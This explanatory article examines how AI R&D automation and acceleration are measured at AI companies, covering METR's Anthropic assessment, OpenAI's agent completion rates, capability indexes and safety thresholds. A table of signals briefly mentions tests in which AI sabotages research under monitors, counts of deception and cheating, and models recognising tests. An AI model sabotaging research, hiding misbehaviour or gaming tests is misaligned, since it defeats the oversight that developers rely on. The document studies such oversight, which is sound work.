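Surveys are also cheap, and a company can use them to assess models it has not released. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than those who use the tools. Greenblatt would choose employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they are not typical of the staff. He is probably right that a few careful answers are more useful than many quick ones. But people who think a lot about AI forecasts may share the same expectations, so a company should publish the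 question and the range of answers along with the average.

Surveys would be much more useful if their answers had recently been checked against measured times. In METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift was about two thirds of what the developers believed. Applying this ratio to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported would give 8, but the ratio comes from 16 developers with much weaker tools, and nothing suggests that it has stayed the same. A company could update the ratio by paying a small group of its own researchers well to do a few randomly chosen tasks without AI, and then asking them how much time they thought AI had saved on the others.

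## Records of AI use inside the companies

When a researcher at an AI company gives a task to an agent, the company can keep the instructions, every step the agent takes and every message the researcher sends afterwards. These records cover unreleased models working on real problems with the company's own tools, and they show whether the researcher had to step in. An outside tester may find that a model can repair a data pipeline, but that doesn't show whether agents already repair most of the pipelines at a particular company while its staff work on something else.

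The drawback of these records is that they describe automation that has already happened. In their March 2026 paper on measuring AI R&D automation, Chan and colleagues warn that by the time many such signals look worrying, there may be much less time left to act. They propose 14 signals covering automation itself, AI progress, and oversight (how well people understand and control the research). They class tests of ability as leading indicators and many of the other signals as lagging ones. The table labels each signal as leading or lagging.

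| Signal | How to compute it | Timing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | Score agents on fixed tasks | Leads | Real goals are vaguer than the tasks |
| Trials of people, agents and teams | Give all three the same tasks and compare the results | Leads | The gap depends on how skilled the people are |
| Tests of oversight | Tell an AI to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and count the attempts that monitors catch | Leads | An AI may act differently when nobody has told it to sabotage anything |
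| Misalignment tests | Count deception, sabotage and cheating in test settings | Leads | Models may recognise the test |
| Computing efficiency | Measure the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Lags | Better data or larger training runs can also cause the gain |
| Staff surveys | Ask about AI use and time saved | Lags | People misjudge their gains and leave out tasks they no longer do |
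| AI in high-stakes decisions | Survey staff whenever they approve a training run, a release or a division of computing power | Lags slightly | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| Researchers' time | Have software classify what is on researchers' screens | Lags slightly | Thinking away from the screen leaves no trace |
| Defects in AI's work | Check random samples of code, analyses and logs, grouped by how closely people reviewed them | Lags | Some defects appear only much later |
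| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Lags | Monitors miss some attempts, and confusion can look like intent |
| Headcount and performance | Count researchers by team and seniority, and compare their output, pay or computing budgets | Lags | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last human task |
| Split of computing power | Divide usage among training, experiments, agents for staff and service to customers | Lags slightly | Customer demand also changes the split |
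| Capital share | Divide spending on computing power by all research spending | Lags | Larger training runs raise it too |
| Permission lists | List what agents may do with and without human approval | Leads slightly | Approval may be a formality |

If agents do everything except set the direction of research, most of these signals will be high while progress stays slow. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but would barely change averages across all research work. A company should therefore also keep a list of the tasks that still need a person, and note when a task comes off it.

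### The capital share of research spending

As AI takes over work from people, a company should spend relatively more on computing power and less on staff. The capital share measures this as

(computing costs for research) / (all research spending, including staff) × 100

Chan and colleagues consider the capital share easy to calculate, since companies already track the costs involved for budgets and taxes, but it is much harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on staff, so computing power makes up 80% of the total, which is its capital share. If agents replace half of the staff and use no extra chips, the share rises to 89% (4/4.5). It also rises to 89% (8/9) if the company keeps everyone and doubles its training runs. If the price of chips halves while the work stays the same, the share drops to 67%.

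The split of computing power helps to tell these cases apart, because it separates the chips that run agents for the company's own researchers from those that train models. If use by researchers grows faster than use by customers, the cause is probably not just the company's growth. But the split can also change for unrelated reasons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs assigned to experiments with these models fell by 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. An outsider would have seen almost no change in the totals, and might have mistaken the change in the split for a change in how research was done.

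### How researchers spend their time

For the time signal, software sorts researchers' activities into ordinary research, such as writing code and designing experiments, and work with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing their output. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from ordinary research to work with AI as strong evidence of automation. But they use "automation" broadly, and this shift alone does not distinguish automation from assistance.

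Suppose two researchers each spend 20 hours a week working with agents, on tasks that would take a person six hours each. One spends five hours guiding an agent through each of four tasks. The other hands over 40 tasks and spends half an hour on each, mostly writing instructions. Their time records look the same, even though the first researcher has to steer the agent constantly and the second hardly at all. Dividing the hours by the number of finished tasks shows this difference.

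Even then, review time per task may fall either because agents make fewer mistakes or because tired researchers have stopped looking for them. A company can find out which by thoroughly checking a random sample of the finished work. If the defect rate stays the same while review time falls, the agents probably need less checking.

How researchers spend their time is also personal information. Software that records their screens would reveal who works slowly, so staff may object to it or change their habits. The company could avoid some of these problems by reporting only medians and averages across many researchers, though these are less useful because senior and junior staff do different work.

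### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

The most direct public evidence on automation comes from OpenAI's November report, which estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. The report groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The longer tasks improved more in relative terms, by a factor of 2.7 compared with 2.0 for the shorter ones. But the averages combine kinds of work with very different results. Some figures in the next table come directly from the report, and others come from coverage of it by TechRadar and by the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

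| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some independent evidence supports the high figure on technical questions. In September, OpenAI said that posts in one of its main internal help channels had declined. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that was getting the questions instead. Unlike a success rate, this evidence does not depend on anyone's judgement of what the agents produced.

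These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they are not the share of research that OpenAI has automated. If agents receive 60% of the work and finish 40% of that without help, the share automated is 24%. OpenAI's agents seem to do little high-level planning, which accounted for only a tiny part of the text they wrote up to August. Text length is a rough measure, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, but the result fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

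The average success rate can also change because researchers delegate different tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve coding systems to run finished models. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of what researchers delegate, and the rest is this kind of coding, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. A company can correct for this by calculating what each month's rate would have been with the same mix of work. The correction is incomplete if researchers also start delegating easier or harder tasks of the same kind.

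A success rate can also overstate automation if it counts tasks in which people intervened. In its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of each task and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeed on 100 of 200 tasks and people intervene in 55 of the 100 successes, the success rate is 50% but the automation rate is at most 22.5%. Some of the other 45 may still need repair, since TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

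Classifier errors will matter more as agents get better. If a classifier wrongly judges one task in ten, in either direction, a true success rate of 90% appears as 82% and a true rate of 99% appears as 89%. Those true rates imply very different speeds of research, so testers would need to use a more accurate classifier, or have people check a sample of the judgments, well before agents reached this range.

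### Was progress flat until the summer?

In a September post, Ramez Naam read an earlier OpenAI chart of success on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI included a similar chart, covering January to July, in its own post that month and said success rates had generally increased. If this is the chart he meant, both readings may be defensible because individual points are imprecise. OpenAI left out points based on fewer than 50 sessions, but a success rate of 35% over exactly 50 sessions still has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a modest rise over half a year could easily look like noise.

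Success rates can also stay flat while agents improve, because researchers tend to give better agents harder work. OpenAI reported that higher-level and longer tasks made up a growing share of what its researchers delegated. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human removes only part of this effect.

Naam's interpretation is hard to extend to October. The success rate had at least doubled since March in both groups of tasks. The choice of tasks alone could explain this only if researchers had shifted sharply towards easier work, and OpenAI had described roughly the opposite shift. The November figures also count only unaided success, whereas the September chart shows interventions separately, so the two may not form a continuous series. Applying the November method to OpenAI's records from January onwards would settle much of the disagreement.

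### Spending on agents

The cost of running agents at OpenAI has grown much faster than their success rate. The table shows researchers' daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

| Date | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
| September 2026 | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October 2026 | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Emberson of Epoch AI fitted a trend that allowed the growth rate to change over time, and the recent rate gives the paper its title, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. METR assumed that skilled engineers cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. By that measure, the median researcher's agents went from costing half as much as a person to twice as much in about two months. This comparison uses OpenAI's list prices, and its real costs are probably lower.

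Agents' running time has grown too. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The November report gives 5.7 per researcher, 11 times as many as in May, but Infobae notes that this is per calendar day. For someone who works five days a week, it comes to about eight per working day, so the increase since August is larger than it looks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16.

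eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the obvious objection that 3.1 times as much agent labour need not produce 3.1 times as much science. An agent that fails and tries again all night costs more than one that succeeds in an hour. A researcher may also start four agents on the same problem and keep one result, which is sensible if her own time is the scarcer resource. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired far more computing power. Spending does show how much a company relies on agents, and a sudden jump is a good reason to look at completion rates. It can't show whether people are steering the agents.

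### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tries to measure the share of all its research that AI does, which OpenAI's completion rates don't show. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades work by level of automation, and at level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led under 1% of its AI research in February and 26% in August.

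"Leads" is a weaker term than automation as defined here, because a supervisor might only read the final result or might correct the agent's course every afternoon. The 26% therefore cannot replace f in Amdahl's formula. If it could, the speed-up would be at most 1/0.74, or 1.35. METR's estimate for the autumn implies that AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, so much of the gain probably came from help with work that people still led. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates are from different months and the formula assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

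Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model may give too much credit to the work of similar models, or accept an agent's confident summary without checking it. The February figure is low enough to rule out a large, constant share of work being wrongly classed as led by Claude. If that share had been 10% of all work, for example, February's figure would have been at least 10%. But there may have been few borderline cases in February and many in August, and generous ratings of those would exaggerate the rise. A change of rating model between the two dates could also exaggerate it.

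Both problems are fairly easy to fix. Anthropic could use the same model to rate the records from both months, and have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. With a sample of 400 pieces of work, a figure of 26% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, far less than the reported rise.

### Why the share of AI-written code says little

Companies most often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure of 50% for new code at Google. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

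In the ten-day study of a learning-rate schedule, AI would write 100% of the code whether the researcher guided an assistant through every function or an agent did the whole study alone. The share of work automated would be zero with the assistant and close to 100% with the agent.

Code that nobody would otherwise have needed also inflates the share, just as it makes Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code harder to interpret. Once the share passes 90%, it can hardly rise further, even if agents have only just started to choose and run experiments. It was a useful sign of how quickly researchers adopted coding agents, but it is now of little use for tracking what those agents do on their own.

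### Which signals separate assistance from automation

The table ranks the signals by how well they distinguish the two laboratories from the discussion of uplift, both of which have an uplift of 3. In the assisted laboratory, a person steers every task, while in the automated one, agents complete two thirds of the work alone.

| Signal | Assisted laboratory | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
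| Share of all research work that agents finish without intervention | 0% | 67% |
| Unaided completion rate on delegated tasks | 0% | High, up to 100% |
| Human time per finished task | A third of the old time on every task | None on two thirds of tasks, unchanged on the rest |
| Share of work that AI "leads" | Low or high, depending on how raters treat supervision | About 67% |
| Permission lists | Agents may need approval at every step | Agents must be free to act alone |
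| Spending on agents | Can be high | Can be high |
| Capital share | Can be high | Can be high |
| Share of code written by AI | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

OpenAI's completion rates rank second because they leave out the work that researchers never delegate. Figures for human time are useful only if the company publishes how the time varies between tasks. The average alone doesn't distinguish the two laboratories, since it is a third of the old time in both. Lists of what agents are permitted to do are useful mainly for ruling automation out. If agents need approval to start a training run, that step is not fully automated, but agents that have permission may not use it.

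The table omits headcount because both laboratories might keep all their researchers and do more research. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so hiring could increase.

### Incentives and outside checks

A company has reasons to publish both high and low figures. A high completion rate helps it sell its coding agents and impress investors and recruits. But the same figure may alarm regulators, and Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Readers can't simply correct for the bias, because its direction may change with the political situation. Companies are probably more tempted to choose a measure that suits them than to falsify a number, since so many definitions are defensible.

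Suppose a company has 100 research tasks of equal length. Researchers give 60 to agents, which finish 26 without help and lead another 10 under supervision. The company could truthfully report that agents complete 43% of their tasks alone (26/60), that AI leads 36% of its research, or that it has automated 26% of it. The percentage depends on which tasks are counted and whether supervised work is included, so OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% do not show which company is further ahead.

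These definitions also affect policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, that governments should rethink assumptions of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. With slightly better agents, the company in this example could pass 50% on one definition while remaining far below it on another.

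Sarma and colleagues say that frontier companies are best placed to track automation, but that each may hesitate to track it or share the results if the others don't. Publishing alone could help a company's competitors, attract regulation or damage its reputation. They propose common standards, through voluntary commitments or government-arranged information-sharing. OpenAI goes further and wants laws that require AI laboratories to track and publish indicators of automation. Such laws would reduce the disadvantage of publishing first, provided that they also set the definitions.

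Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Companies can report two of their candidate signals, capital share and the split of computing power, without describing individual projects. Outsiders can also estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. But these signals are among the least useful for distinguishing assistance from automation. The better ones depend on internal logs, so checking them requires access to the company and some agreement about what the checkers may publish.

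For such a check, the company could give outside reviewers a complete list of agent sessions for a month, and the reviewers could pick several hundred at random. For each one, they would record whether a person stepped in, whether the result was usable and how long the task would have taken without AI. The reviewers have to make the selection themselves because the company could choose sessions that support its figures. The reviewers would also need a sample of the researchers' own working time, to find the work that nobody gave to an agent.

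## Detecting a change in the pace of AI progress

Agents may finish more work every month while the company's models improve no faster than before. The most direct way to check for acceleration is to plot the capability of each new model against time, fit a line, and see whether its slope has increased. The new slope divided by the old one measures the acceleration, whatever its cause.

Detecting a change in pace requires a scale that lasts for years, which a single benchmark cannot provide. Models score close to zero on a new benchmark, then improve quickly, then reach its ceiling, so scores accelerate and then level off even if progress is steady. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score per model.

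### How an index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI and Anthropic both use item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for one such index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

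Suppose an easy benchmark has questions of difficulty 0, a hard one has questions of difficulty 2, and a is 1 throughout. A model with ability 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. A newer model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which corresponds to an ability of 3. Testers can therefore rank the two models without giving the newer one the easy questions. In practice, a program finds the combination of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the results. Testers can then use overlapping benchmarks to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model, even if the two were never given the same test.

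The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. To make its mathematics index comparable with the ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those models. One point also corresponds to about 17% more training compute, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling. If the best models gain 14 points a year, one point is 26 days of progress.

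A point on the scale does not represent a fixed amount of usefulness. The scale depends on which questions it includes, and scores can rise faster than general ability if developers train their models for those kinds of question.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. The ratio of two slopes on the same index is easier to compare between the two indexes because it does not depend on the size of a point.

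### How long a doubling takes to stand out

Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, close to the 13.6 that Anthropic reported for its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. If the pace doubles, the index gains 28 points a year, and after three months the newest model is 3.5 points above the old trend.

Individual models also scatter around the line, because benchmarks are noisy and some training runs turn out better than others. If we assume this scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, a model has to be about 4 points above the old line before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the pace of progress doubles, it takes three to four months for a gap that large to appear. Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect.

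| Acceleration | New rate per year | Extra points after three months | Time until the extra reaches 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18 points | 1.1 | 11 months |
| 1.5 | 21 points | 1.8 | 7 months |
| 2 | 28 points | 3.5 | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 42 points | 7.0 | 1.7 months |

Even then, one high score may only mean that one model is unusually good, so testers need several models to show that the slope has changed. With one new model a month, the same scatter and a well-known old slope, they need about six models to tell a doubled slope from an unchanged one.

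Someone who chooses the starting date after seeing where the line on the graph seems to bend will also find accelerations that are not there. If they test five dates, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

The signal arrives well after the acceleration begins, because an advance in research affects the index only once a developer has used it to train a model and tested the result. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research in January, and the first models to benefit are complete in April. The difference becomes clear around mid-July, after half a year of research at double speed. Outsiders who see only released models have to wait longer. A change of slope is therefore a poor early-warning signal, but it measures the outcome people are worried about, so an acceleration shows up whether it comes from agents working alone or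 from researchers with better tools.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

AI progress need not be linear, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight types of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch applied the curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

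A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, a period chosen in advance, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether leaving out individual models changed the ranking of the curves.

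Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions on those measures came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML, but this is only weak evidence of steady progress because the benchmark has about a year of data from before reasoning models.

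This acceleration seems to have come from a new way of building models. Epoch AI cannot say which part mattered most, because within a few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power for each answer. The acceleration shows that the line can become much steeper without AI doing the research. METR's later comparison at Anthropic starts in March 2024, so its old slope already includes the first reasoning models.

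Several curves that steepen continuously predicted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up also mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

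Zvi quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, the amount of code staff produced, and the history of efficiency gains in different parts of training. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data.

METR fitted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the old rate was 14 points a year, the new rate is about 27, with an interval of 21 to 39.

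The newest scores came from three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Scores at the end of a short series strongly affect its slope, and these three raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi. By METR's dating, the acceleration had begun almost a year before that documentation.

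METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out. Rodriguez writes that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate, but Bot Mutiny gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and 1.1 is hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty within one method.

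METR's overall judgement, which is looser than the interval, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

### A steeper line or one big step

Toby Ord interprets the scores differently. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, once Ord allows for that jump, the remaining trend shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

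This objection is serious because a single jump can make a fitted line much steeper. Suppose a developer completes a model every three months, and its models improve by 14 points a year apart from one jump of 6 points halfway through the year. A line that starts on the old trend at the beginning of the year and fits the four new models as closely as possible rises by 21 points a year. The method would therefore show an acceleration by a factor of 1.5, although the underlying pace never changed. A jump of this size is realistic. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, but placed Claude Opus 4.7, which it released later, only 1.0 point above.

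Later models can distinguish a jump from a doubled pace, because a jump adds the same 6 points to all of them, while a doubled pace adds another 14 points every year. Zvi accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing only a step at Mythos, but he says the unreleased models rule this out. Ord's figure is also above 1, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the acceleration.

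Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, and that Anthropic removed this evidence from the public report. METR says the removed evidence made it take the finding more seriously. But outsiders have not seen that evidence, and it is hard to rule out a figure of 1.4 using only what METR could publish.

One version of METR's own analysis also produced 1.4, but for a different reason. Bot Mutiny reports that this version included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Rodriguez describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up.

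While a company is catching up, its scores rise faster than the best scores in the industry. Suppose the best models from any developer used to gain 14 points a year and now gain 20, an acceleration by a factor of about 1.4. A company that starts the year 7 points behind and ends it level gains 27 points. If it also used to gain 14 a year, its own acceleration is a factor of about 1.9, but 7 of those 27 points came from closing the gap, and it can't gain more that way once it has caught up. However, if rivals tuned their models to the benchmarks, their scores may be a worse guide to real ability than Anthropic's.

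Pooling data from several companies can also show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd gives the example of frontier companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. An index of the best models can steepen in the same way when a developer that improves faster takes the lead, so testers should publish a separate trend line for each company as well as a combined one.

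The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of METR's finding with public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but ended up convinced. Zvi notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that they chose their methods to find one.

### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI has added 80% of the old pace and other causes have added 20%, so AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, the same share means that AI alone would make it only 1.24 times as fast.

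METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was already growing before the acceleration. At 4.5 points per doubling, training compute that triples every year adds about 7 points a year to the index, both before and after the acceleration. For compute alone to raise the index's growth from 14 points a year to 27, it would have to grow more than twentyfold a year. METR had Anthropic's internal figures, where such growth would be obvious. Average growth can still hide the effect of one unusually large run, so this finding does not fully answer Ord.

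A change in how developers use their compute could also steepen the line for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised results of January 2026, attributes the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning starts at 3% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute grows threefold, its share reaches 10% after one year and 33% after two. In the third year it would need more than the total, so its growth has to slow. METR had compute figures for each kind of training, so it could check for this at Anthropic.

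Hiring, new data or a major discovery could also have contributed. According to Rodriguez, METR's view is that such causes may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This argument is less convincing for a discovery. Epoch AI found that reasoning models kept improving two to three times as fast as other models, so a new method can speed up progress for much longer than a few months.

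The positive evidence that AI caused the acceleration comes from timing and interviews. The acceleration seems to start in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found very promising directions entirely because people could have Claude try ten ideas and see which worked. METR gave little weight to the staff's informal polls but considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

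The timing fits less well than it first appears. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the line began to steepen, and that AI's role has grown since. For the pace to have stayed near double all year, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the other contributions shrank. This is possible, and the scores are noisy enough that they could hide considerable variation in the pace. But in that case the starting date is little evidence of AI's effect, because AI was not yet the main cause.

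Comparing different parts of the company would be a better test. If AI caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up most in the areas where researchers use it most. METR had surveys by team and separate histories of progress for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so some of the data for this comparison may already exist. Without such a comparison, 80% is an informed guess, and METR calls the uncertainty substantial.

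### An acceleration without full automation

The gain at Anthropic came mainly from assistance. Researchers there reported only early signs of Claude doing independent research, in several parts of the training process. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

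A company that tested only for full automation would therefore have had a negative result all year, while its progress became about twice as fast. The result would have been correct but would have missed most of what mattered. METR had criticised this gap in Anthropic's argument in May. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

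A given speedup in AI progress shortens the time available for safety work equally whether it comes from AI assisting researchers or from automating their work. Agents might need 13 to 14 months to get from two-day projects to month-long ones, but at twice the pace they would need less than seven. A developer that had planned a year of security or monitoring work for that interval would be only about halfway through when it ended.

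Developers still need tests for automation, because the pace of progress could change within weeks once agents no longer need steering, and the index would take months to show it. They need a measure of acceleration to track their current pace and tests of unaided research to judge whether it could suddenly increase.

### What the index leaves out

METR acknowledges that the AECI, which consists of tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the real improvement. Nobody knows whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though a program can score its tasks.

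Tests can also understate an acceleration. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Exam-style tests miss this progress because they give no points for solving famous open problems. METR also names two possible errors in the estimate, according to Infobae. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change in pace look larger than it is. The estimate could also prove too low if further automation of research tasks speeds up progress again.

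### Bottlenecks and the coming year

METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic improvement, data, or compute for training and experiments. However, METR is not confident in this finding because its view of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

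The finding is that progress can continue, which is a weaker claim than that it will keep speeding up. For example, a shortage of compute for experiments could hold the pace at double the old rate for years. METR still thinks that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It could not rule out progress becoming much faster within six months.

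The slope would give little warning of such a change. Suppose the pace has just reached 28 points a year. If it stays there, the index gains 28 points in the next year, and if it doubles again over that year, the index gains about 40. But the two paths are only 4 points apart after seven months, and the time it takes to train and test the models would delay detection further.

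## From measurements to a decision that a threshold is crossed

Anthropic had said in advance that a doubling of its pace of progress would call for much stronger safeguards. METR's estimate of 1.9 therefore raised the question of whether the company had crossed that threshold. The answer depends on how Anthropic worded the threshold, how much certainty is required, and who decides.

### What the thresholds cover

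A capability threshold concerns what a model can do without people, an uplift threshold how much it helps researchers, and an acceleration threshold how fast AI progress has become. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has one capability threshold and one acceleration threshold for AI research, and crossing either is enough.

A model crosses the capability threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, agents that did all their work for $4 billion would count.

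The acceleration threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. This means double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

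OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had thresholds of all three kinds, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had thresholds of two kinds. Either company may have revised its thresholds since.

| Company | Threshold | Kind | Measurement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Capability | Whole research projects without help, with costs recorded |
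| Anthropic (2026) | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | Acceleration | Slope of a capabilities index, plus evidence on the cause |
| OpenAI (2025) | Every researcher gains as much as from a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Uplift | Trials, and surveys that ask about value |
| OpenAI (2025) | An agent surpasses human research scientists | Capability | Open-ended questions that experts review |
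| OpenAI (2025) | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration | Slope of a capabilities index |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model could do all the work of any team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Capability | That team's real projects, without help |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Acceleration | Slope of a capabilities index, plus evidence on the cause |

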